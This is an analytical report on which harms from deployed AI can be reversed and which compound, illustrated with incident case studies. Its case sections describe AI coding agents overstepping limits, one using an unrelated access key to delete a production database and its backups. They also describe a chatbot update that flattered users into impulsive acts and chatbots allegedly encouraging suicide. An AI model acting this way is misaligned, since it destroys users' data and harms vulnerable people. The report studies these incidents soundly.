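# Which harms from deployed AI can be reversed, and which accumulate

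## What makes an AI harm reversible, and what makes it compound?

Only some of the harms done by artificial intelligence (AI) can be reversed. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives three customers the wrong closing time one morning. A clerk notices at noon, the shop corrects the answer and writes to the customers, and by evening nothing remains of the error. Now suppose an intruder copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from a company's server. Even if the company fixes the security hole within an hour, it cannot retrieve the copy, and whoever has it can run the model and alter it.

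A harm is reversible to the extent that someone can restore what it damaged. It compounds if the damage produces more damage. Both properties depend on the setting as well as the AI system, so the same model flaw can do temporary harm in one place and permanent harm in another.

### Three things people call a fix

A deployment harm is harm that a person, organisation or thing suffers because of how a deployed AI system behaves, or because of who has got hold of it. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a usable test for linking a harm to a system. It requires that the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. By that test, the 2018 collision in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona is an AI harm, because the car's model struggled to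 classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi does not meet the test, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance. The test also covers harm from misuse and from systems that work exactly as their makers intended.

Hoffmann and Frase based the test on incident reports, and it suits single events better than slow changes. If a doctor gradually loses a skill by relying on AI, nobody can identify the day it happened. Evidence of such harm has to come from comparing different groups of people, or the same people over time.

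Calling an AI problem "fixed" can mean that its source has stopped, that the victims have back what they lost (restoration), or that they have received something in its place (compensation). The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase list among the most public incidents to implicate an algorithmic system, illustrate the difference. Regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing rewrote the flight software, which dealt with the source. An airline can replace an aircraft, which restores what it had before. But the crashes also killed 346 people, and payments to their families compensate for those deaths without restoring what was lost.

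When the loss is money, restoration and compensation are nearly the same, since any payment of the same amount replaces what was lost. This probably explains why people who think first of financial loss take AI harms to be mostly reversible. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, defines reversibility as the degree to which those affected can return to their situation before the impact, or to an equivalent one. This definition does not sharply separate restoration from compensation. An equivalent job may well restore someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejected, but it is harder to say what would be equivalent to a lost reputation.

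Official language can fail to distinguish between stopping the source of a harm and repairing the harm. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains commitments that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI ("GPAI") models can sign. Under the Code, a serious incident counts as "resolved" once the developer has adopted measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The "if possible" condition is sensible because no developer can promise to undo every harm, but it also allows a developer to close an incident while the harm remains.

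### Five measures of a harm's course

Onset delay is the time from deployment to the first harm. Detection delay runs from that first harm until someone able to act recognises it. Together, the two delays make up the harm's latency. Repair time runs from recognition until someone stops or corrects the source. Residue is the harm that remains after the source has stopped. Growth is the rate at which the residue rises or falls.

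An invented case shows how much any one of these figures can leave out. A bank starts using a credit-scoring model on 1 March, and the model wrongly refuses its first good customer on 11 March. Refused customers complain, but to different branches, so an analyst with the authority to suspend the model doesn't see the pattern until 10 May. The bank withdraws the model on 12 May. The onset delay is ten days, the detection delay sixty and the repair time two. A manager could truthfully report that the bank fixed the problem in two days. The residue is everyone wrongly refused over the two months. Some will apply again, but others have lost the house they meant to buy. The residue grows if other lenders can see the refusals and turn the same people down because of them.

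The definition of detection delay includes the words "someone able to act" because people who notice a harm can't always stop it. The refused customers knew in March that something was wrong, but their knowledge did not shorten the harm because none of them could switch off the model.

A developer may need only an afternoon to withdraw a faulty update, but a user who relied on it loses work, and a third party who never chose the system may lose more than either of them, without knowing whom to ask for redress. A harm that is easy to stop can therefore be hard to undo, and the organisation that decides on the release usually sees only the effort of stopping it. Recovery is also harder for some people than for others. The Council of Europe tells assessors to expect the effort required to vary between groups, depending on their age, their position in society and the circumstances of the harm.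 For example, a benefit payment that arrives six weeks late restores a household with savings almost completely, but a household without savings will have missed rent in the meantime.

### Severity is a separate matter

Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from how severe it is. In October 2020, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed the play. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show that people disagree about whether this is a harm at all. If it is, hardly anyone would call it grave, but it is irreversible because nobody can watch that match live again. A grave harm can still be reversible, as when a fault cuts off a hospital's records for a day and the staff recover every file before any patient suffers.

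The Council of Europe treats reversibility as part of severity, along with scale (how serious the consequence is) and scope (how many people it reaches and for how long). OpenAI treats reversibility and severity as separate criteria. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if it meets five criteria. One is severity, which requires that the harm kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Another is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure exists to remedy it. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

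Treating reversibility as part of severity suits an assessor who needs a single ranking of what to mitigate first. It is less useful for deciding when to act, because a large repairable harm and a small permanent one can get the same score, even though only the first can be repaired later. OpenAI's wording is useful here because the "or" separates two reasons why later correction fails. An instantaneous harm leaves no time to respond, while an irremediable one can't be repaired however long the response lasts.

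Whether a harm can be reversed does not settle whether it is acceptable. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) compares how eleven ethical theories treat reversibility. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, give it great weight. In theories built on duties or rights it is secondary, because a violation stays wrong even if someone later undoes its effects.

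### A stock of harm

A short equation connects the five measures. Let S(t) be the amount of harm present at the end of period t, in whatever unit fits the case: wrong records, say, or people without a skill they used to have. Then

S(t+1) = (1 − d + g)S(t) + e

where e is the new harm that the source adds in each period, d is the share of the existing harm that fades or that someone repairs during the period, and g is the share that reproduces. If g is 0.05, every hundred units of existing harm bring about five more.

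Stopping the source sets e to zero but leaves d and g unchanged. The stock is then multiplied by (1 − d + g) each period, so after k periods it equals (1 − d + g)^k times its size when the source stopped. It shrinks if this factor is below one, stays constant if the factor equals one, and grows if the factor is above one.

If d = 1 and g = 0, the factor is zero. The stock then never holds more than the latest period's new harm, and it is empty one period after the source stops.

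When d = g = 0, the factor is one. Each period adds e and nothing leaves, so n periods of operation produce a stock of n times e, which remains after operation stops.

If g is greater than d, the factor exceeds one and the stock rises even though e is zero. This harm is compounding in the strict sense because it keeps growing without the AI system that began it.

When d is greater than g but less than one, the stock of harm fades gradually after the source stops, rather than ending at once or staying. While the source is still running, the stock rises towards a ceiling of e/(d − g). At that level, the harm removed each period by fading and repair, minus the harm added by reproduction, equals the new harm from the source. For example, if the source adds 100 units a week and the net loss is a tenth of the stock each week, the ceiling is 1,000 units.

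Environmental economists make a similar distinction among pollutants. Noise is a flow pollutant, whose damage ends when the machine stops. Lead and carbon dioxide are stock pollutants, whose damage depends on how much has built up, so cutting emissions slows the buildup but does not remove what is already there. Soil and oceans absorb some of a stock pollutant, which corresponds to d. A typical stock pollutant does not multiply, so g is zero. An invasive species is a better comparison for harm that grows by itself, since it keeps spreading even without further introductions.

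The next figures are also invented. Starting from zero harm, a source adds 100 units a week for four weeks and then stops. The table shows the harm present at the end of each period, rounded to whole units.

| Kind of harm | Week 1 | Week 4, when the source stops | Week 5 | One year after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with its source (d = 1, g = 0) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fades by degrees (d = 0.1, g = 0) | 100 | 344 | 310 | 1 |
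| Stays (d = g = 0) | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Grows by itself (g − d = 0.05) | 100 | 431 | 453 | about 5,450 |

When the source stops, the growing harm is only about 8 per cent larger than the harm that merely persists, and nobody could tell them apart in real, noisy data. A year later, the growing harm is more than thirteen times the size of the other. An investigator who measures the remaining harm only once, just after the fix, therefore learns little about which kind it is and has to measure again later.

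Delay also increases the amount of repair needed. Holding the growing stock steady requires repairing an additional 5 per cent of it each week, which is about 22 units in the first week after the stop and about 272 units per week a year later. If repair outpaces reproduction, the harm begins to shrink, so whether a harm compounds depends on how much repair is being done.

The number of periods in which e applies is the detection delay plus the repair time. For a harm that stays, doubling that number doubles the residue. For the growing harm in the table, eight weeks instead of four would leave about 955 units, a little more than double. Where harm clears as fast as it arrives, a longer detection delay leaves no larger residue, but more people are still harmed. S doesn't capture this because it measures the harm present at a given time, not the total people have suffered.

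The equation makes four simplifications that call for caution. It holds g constant, whereas actual growth slows once a harm runs out of people, files or institutions to reach. It requires a single unit for all harm, but a wrongful arrest and a deleted photograph cannot be added together. It uses a single figure, d, for both natural fading, which is free, and repair, which happens only if someone pays for it. It also omits compensation, which may be just and generous and still leave S unchanged.

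### Four classes of harm

The three kinds of behaviour in the equation yield four classes because harm that stays can arrive in two ways. It may come in a burst that is over before anyone can respond, or it may build up to the same total through additions too small to attract attention individually. The two cases can have the same values of d and g but differ in the pace of e and the length of the detection delay.

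| Class | How it arrives | After the source stops | Values in the equation | Provisional example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly corrected | Someone notices soon and can reach everything affected | Little or nothing remains | d near 1, g near 0 | A wrong chatbot answer that staff correct before anyone acts on it |
| Fast but permanent | At once, or before anyone can respond | Most of it stays | d and g near 0, e in one burst | A copied file of model weights |
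| Slowly accumulating | In small additions, over a long latency | The total stays or fades over years | d small, g no greater than d, e small and steady | Skills that people lose because a machine does the task |
| Compounding | Quickly or slowly | It grows until repair outpaces reproduction | g greater than d | Faulty AI output that enters the training data of later models, which then produce more of it |

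The examples are initial guesses, and later evidence may change how a harm is classified. People who stop practising a skill might recover it within weeks of taking the task back, in which case d is larger than the table assumes. Faulty training data might turn out to be easy to filter, which would lower g. Harms also often become harder to reverse. The chatbot's wrong answer leaves the top row as soon as a customer acts on it and misses a deadline that no one will extend. The Council of Europe tells assessors to consider whether delay in addressing a harm could make it less reversible. People draw finer distinctions for particular purposes. Researchers sort the actions of AI agents into five classes of recovery, and lawyers have their own definitions of irreversible harm.

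### Reversibility in earlier taxonomies

Most existing taxonomies of AI harm classify harms by who or what is harmed or by what went wrong. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), one of the most widely used comes from Weidinger and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, who divide risks into six groups, including misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme classifies risks by cause, including whether the cause arose before or after deployment, but this timing doesn't indicate how long the harm will last.

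In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to help build a scheme of nine main categories and 69 sub-categories. They also compared fourteen earlier taxonomies and noted the main feature of each, including severity, the difference between tangible and intangible harm, and the difference between observed and anticipated risks. Reversibility is not among these features, but each taxonomy gets only one line, so some may have mentioned it in passing. Hoffmann and Frase separate harm that has happened from harm that might happen, and they left even severity and spread to later versions of their framework.

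Khan and Prithula come closest to the measures above. They rank eleven categories of harm by irreversibility, with environmental harm first and financial or occupational harm last. They also name several "meta-harms", factors that shape how a harm develops without being harms themselves, including delayed appearance, invisibility, and self-reinforcing feedback. The ranking is the weaker part, because each category contains both extremes, so knowing a harm's category does little to predict whether it will last. They rank infrastructure damage above physical and medical harm, yet by their own description infrastructure damage is partly reversible, while physical harm ranges from death to minor injuries that heal.

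Regulators have gone further than most researchers in treating reversibility as a distinct characteristic of risk. The European Union's Code lists the characteristics that can add to a systemic risk, with separate entries for risks that materialise faster than anyone can mitigate them, risks that compound or cascade, and risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse. "Compounding" is broader in the Code than in the equation because it includes one risk triggering a different one.

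Canada's federal government ties reversibility to the size of the impact. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated government decisions into four levels. Impacts at the lowest level are slight and will often be "reversible and brief", while those at the highest are very high and often "irreversible and perpetual". A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), lists size, reversibility and duration in turn at each level, but all three still get worse together from one level to the next. A slight but permanent harm therefore has no obvious level, and neither does a grave harm that officials can fully repair.

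The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns the impact level through a questionnaire, which has 65 risk questions worth at most 169 points. Reversibility and duration fall under the impact section, whose 20 questions also cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment. That section is worth at most 52 points, and the data section is worth up to 55. In principle, a system that received every impact point and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent and be rated "moderate impact", the second-lowest level.

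## What does a quick fix repair, and what does it leave behind?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, because nobody else holds a copy. Most chatbots work this way. The company can change the model's instructions, filter its answers, go back to an earlier version, withdraw a feature or retrain the model. These corrections address the source of a harm, but they don't undo the effects of an answer somebody has already acted on or restore a file the system has already deleted.

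### How companies correct a hosted model

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Once someone has written and checked the new text, it can reach all users the same day. But the change doesn't alter the model's weights, so the bad tendency remains, and the model may not follow the new text every time.

An output filter checks each answer before anyone sees it. xAI said it had added one in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok published antisemitic comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A filter requires no change to the model, but a loose one misses abuse in unfamiliar wording, and a strict one blocks answers to a history teacher's questions about Nazi propaganda.

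A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. It is the most predictable of the quick fixes because the company already knows how the old version behaves, but it removes whatever the update had improved. A rollback works only if the company has kept the old version and the surrounding software is still compatible with it. Some users may have grown attached to the newer version.

Withdrawing a feature takes it away from everyone who used it properly, so companies have a reason to withdraw as little as possible. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. DW reported that in January X stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Gizmodo pointed out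 that the rules still differed between the Grok account and the separate Grok tab. Limiting new images also does not remove existing ones. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Retraining usually takes the longest and costs the most, but it can remove a tendency that a prompt or filter only hides. It can also create a new fault, because a change aimed at one kind of answer affects others.

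### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with a retrained version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. During this training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version agreed with users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

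The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Detecting the problem therefore took about three days. After that, the first mitigation took a few hours, and the full rollback was complete within two days.

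OpenAI could have avoided the harm. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the pre-release checks measured flattery, and a small trial group of users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. Users' approval was a poor guide because people tend to enjoy flattery, and the same kind of approval had probably helped cause the fault.

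ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of them probably experienced only a few days of excessive praise. But the fix would not have restored the job of anyone who had resigned with the chatbot's encouragement, and we don't know how many people did something similar. In its longer account, OpenAI promised better tests, an extra trial phase and clearer announcements. It did not mention any attempt to find or help users who had acted on bad advice.

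### Grok's abusive posts

xAI's trouble in July 2025 began with instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed some code connected to Grok's account on X, and a set of outdated instructions came back into use. They led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and it referred to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. A bad prompt can evidently spread as fast as a good one.

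The change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI later removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new prompt. The 16 hours include both detection and repair, and the company didn't say how long each took. xAI still reacted much faster than OpenAI had, probably because anybody could see Grok's abusive posts and complain about them, whereas ChatGPT flattered people in private.

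The same publicity made the posts harder to erase. xAI said it was removing them, but The Decoder illustrated its article with a screenshot of one, and deleting the original post doesn't remove such copies.

### Who pays for an invented court case

A chatbot can invent a court judgment in seconds. Once a lawyer cites it in a brief, the opposing side has to search for a judgment that doesn't exist, and the judge has to find out how the citation got into the brief. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) traces what followed in three American cases.

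In New York, lawyers suing an airline over a personal injury cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge ordered them to produce copies of the opinions, scheduled a hearing, and fined two attorneys and their firm $5,000. A Utah attorney had to pay the opponent's legal fees, refund the client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. In a California case against an insurer, the judge asked the lawyers to explain the errors in their brief, and they submitted a revised version that still contained false citations. The judge struck the briefs from the record and ordered two law firms to pay the defence $31,000.

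None of the news reports that Popchanovska and colleagues used for these cases mentions any restriction on the AI tools. The courts made the immediate corrections one case at a time, so the next lawyer could make the same mistake with the same tool. The payments compensated some people who had lost time or money, but they did not restore the lost hours, and the California client no longer had the briefs on the record.

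Invented precedents do more harm if the judge doesn't notice them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a survey of cases added to the AI Incident Database between May and July, lists a case in which India's National Company Law Tribunal reportedly relied on them. A lawyer can withdraw a false brief, but correcting a ruling takes a further decision by a tribunal or a higher court. Until then, other lawyers may cite the ruling in good faith. If they do, the harm has begun to reproduce, and g in the equation is above zero. Well-resourced firms make these errors too. The roundup also lists an April 2026 emergency bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, that reportedly contained AI-generated errors.

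### Responses in 9,705 incident entries

Popchanovska and colleagues drew these cases from a much larger study of how people respond when AI fails. They took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list every step that anyone took after the incident to contain it, investigate it or deal with its consequences. The model found such steps in 6,902 articles. After losing nine of these to a formatting fault, the researchers used the model to sort the other 6,893 into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry.

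The researchers checked both stages. For the extraction, a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 extracted statements from 100 randomly chosen articles with the originals and judged 86.7 per cent faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements dropped a hedge or an attribution. For the sorting, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The researchers measured overlap as the number of labels that two raters shared, divided by the number that either had used. It was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. The model agreed with each person at least as much as they agreed with each other, although 0.66 is not a demanding standard.

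Depending on the database, 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of the classified entries are labelled as involving the restriction or withdrawal of a system. This is roughly 14 to 18 per cent of all 9,705 entries, though some of the excluded articles may not have described an AI incident. The label is also sometimes wrong. The technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after finding errors in them, but neither entry about this received the label. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer did receive it, because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

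The true share of incidents that lead to a fix is probably higher, because news coverage misses most internal work. Lawsuits and regulators' orders are public, but companies usually record retraining, bug fixes and monitoring changes only in their own files, and journalists learn of them if the company chooses to mention them. Relying on one article per incident adds to the undercount. For the AI Incident Database, that article was the first report linked to the incident, which may well have appeared before anyone had repaired anything.

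Popchanovska and colleagues stress that a reported response does not show that anyone repaired the harm. Some responses are only promises, and others address the source of the harm but do nothing for the victim. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline said it would update the chatbot but did not refund him. He got about C$812 only when a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

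### Three deletions and three recoveries

Incident records can also omit a repair that did happen, as in two cases involving AI agents, systems that act through software by running commands or changing files. The OECD's monitor lists "significant data loss" in its entries for both, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), but in each case the owner got the data back.

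PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. More than 30 hours later, the founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. By then PocketOS was running on a backup three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane had spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

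Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the database, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Until that week, a deletion ordered through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately with no way to undo it, while the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway now allows 48 hours for both.

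DataTalks.Club runs online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored list of what exists. He had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything a second time. Grigorev soon stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude Code to remove them and then gave it the old files. Claude Code loaded the old list, which described the real system, and used Terraform to destroy everything on it. This deleted two and a half years of students' work at about 11 p.m. on 26 February, along with every snapshot that Grigorev could see.

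In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes how he got the data back. Around midnight he paid his host, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for faster support, which raised his cloud bill by about 10 per cent. Within the hour, AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. The database was back about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

In the third case, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs from 15 years, with a command that bypasses the computer's trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about a feature of the company's iCloud storage service that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* includes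 the recovery, which shows that such a record can cover later developments.

All three owners recovered their data from a copy that they had not known about or could not see, held by the company that stored their data. The backups they were counting on were gone or months out of date. The agents did much the same thing in all three cases, so whether the loss was permanent depended almost entirely on the storage company and on how soon someone noticed. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* sets the limit at 30 days, so if Davidov's wife had not opened that folder for five weeks, the deletion would probably have been permanent.

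All three cases ended in recovery, but three cases are too few to estimate a recovery rate. Crane's post was widely read, and people with a smaller audience may be less likely to recover their data. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without any AI involved. In antjanlaban's thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Since Railway says it keeps disaster backups for all customers, that data may have been recoverable too.

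The disaster backups also have limits. After the PocketOS recovery, a customer asked for the same help after losing data to a command inside the database that left the volume intact. The answer on Railway's forum was that the backups did not cover this kind of loss (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a Google Antigravity agent that reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive, and it does not mention a recovery.

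### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for assessing, before an agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action. The paper applies them to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 (62.1%) |
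| R1, restorable | Putting the recorded earlier state back | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read information. Waghmare and Sufi class 115 of the 203 that can change something, or 57 per cent, as irreversible. One reason is that they count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it.

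Exact restoration has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both failed the second condition because only the host's staff could reach the surviving copy, so their deletions are R3 at best. PocketOS also failed the third, because rental customers had turned up and found no bookings. The photographs come closest to R1 because any iCloud user can open the recovery page, although Davidov needed a phone call to learn that it existed.

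How easily an action can be reversed, like how easily a harm can be, depends on the setting. Railway's 48-hour delay made a command far easier to reverse without changing its purpose. Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain input box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor that allows formatting was lost in all three.

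The labels for the 536 tools are drafts written with AI assistance, and they deserve some caution. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 matched the draft, 67 were rated harder to reverse, and only six were rated easier. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count incidental effects, such as a notification that goes out when a file changes. The review was not independent, so it cannot show which set of ratings is right. The percentages count tools rather than uses, and an agent may call a reading tool a thousand times for each message it sends.

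### When restoring an old copy destroys newer work

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments are stronger evidence than their labels, because the researchers carried out the actions and checked the results. In one set, they saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it. Restoring the copy worked in all four test files when nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. When someone had later edited a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased that person's work along with the agent's change, again in all four.

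A more careful method compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only the agent's changes. It preserved the later work in all four files when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged, so a person would have to decide what to keep.

The same thing happened in databases. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery. In Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project, an agent saved a version and a colleague saved another on top of it. The documented undo command then removed the colleague's version from the project's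 history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

These were small tests on invented data, and the researchers chose them to check particular claims about recovery, so they don't show how often restoration goes wrong in practice. But the mechanism is general, and the later a mistake is found, the more new work a restore can overwrite. A minute after an agent's mistake, there is usually no newer work to lose. PocketOS had been running on its old backup for two or three days when Railway found the missing database, and its customers had spent part of that time re-entering bookings by hand. Putting the recovered copy in place would have erased those entries.

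## When does a correctable error do permanent harm to a person?

PocketOS recovered its database because its host had another copy, but nobody can restore a person's health or lost years that way. An error that engineers could correct in an afternoon does permanent harm when it injures someone, when it puts out material that others copy, or when it runs for years before someone able to stop it recognises the problem.

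### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, told him about methods and discouraged him from talking to his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. If no one able to act read those flags, the detection delay continued despite them.

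In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but says it "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company says that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also argues that he got around the warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character.

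In August 2025 OpenAI announced that its newer model, GPT-5, would offer crisis resources more readily, and that parents would be able to monitor their children's use. These changes may protect other teenagers. Rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update could not have helped Adam, because OpenAI released that update 13 days after he died.

Many more families have sued since then. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported that a San Francisco court had joined a dozen suits. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in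 April 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. If that is true, a serious failure happened about eight months after OpenAI announced its improvements.

So far the courts have mostly dealt with procedure. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products, while the families say that its design choices are defects. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the judge refused to dismiss or pause that case. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October,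 according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These too are allegations, and OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

It is hard to establish that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide because so many people use it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal thinking or planning. Some of them would have died by suicide without the chatbot, so a death after a conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it. But if the chatbot's answers led even one in 100,000 of those people to suicide, 12 would die.

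An earlier case involved Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide in February 2024 after a relationship of several months with one of the chatbots. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that in a case like this no single answer has to break a safety rule, so a filter that checks one answer at a time can miss the harm. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with his mother and several other families. The settlements may compensate the families, but we don't know what a court would have found.

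### Injuries from driverless cars

Investigators can often establish the cause of a road injury from the vehicle's own records. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as designed after such an impact, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

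The error that led the Cruise vehicle to drag the woman was narrow, and a software update could correct it. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after similar crashes. The woman had suffered serious injuries, and Cruise later settled with her. The company at first stressed, accurately, that a human driver had hit her, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

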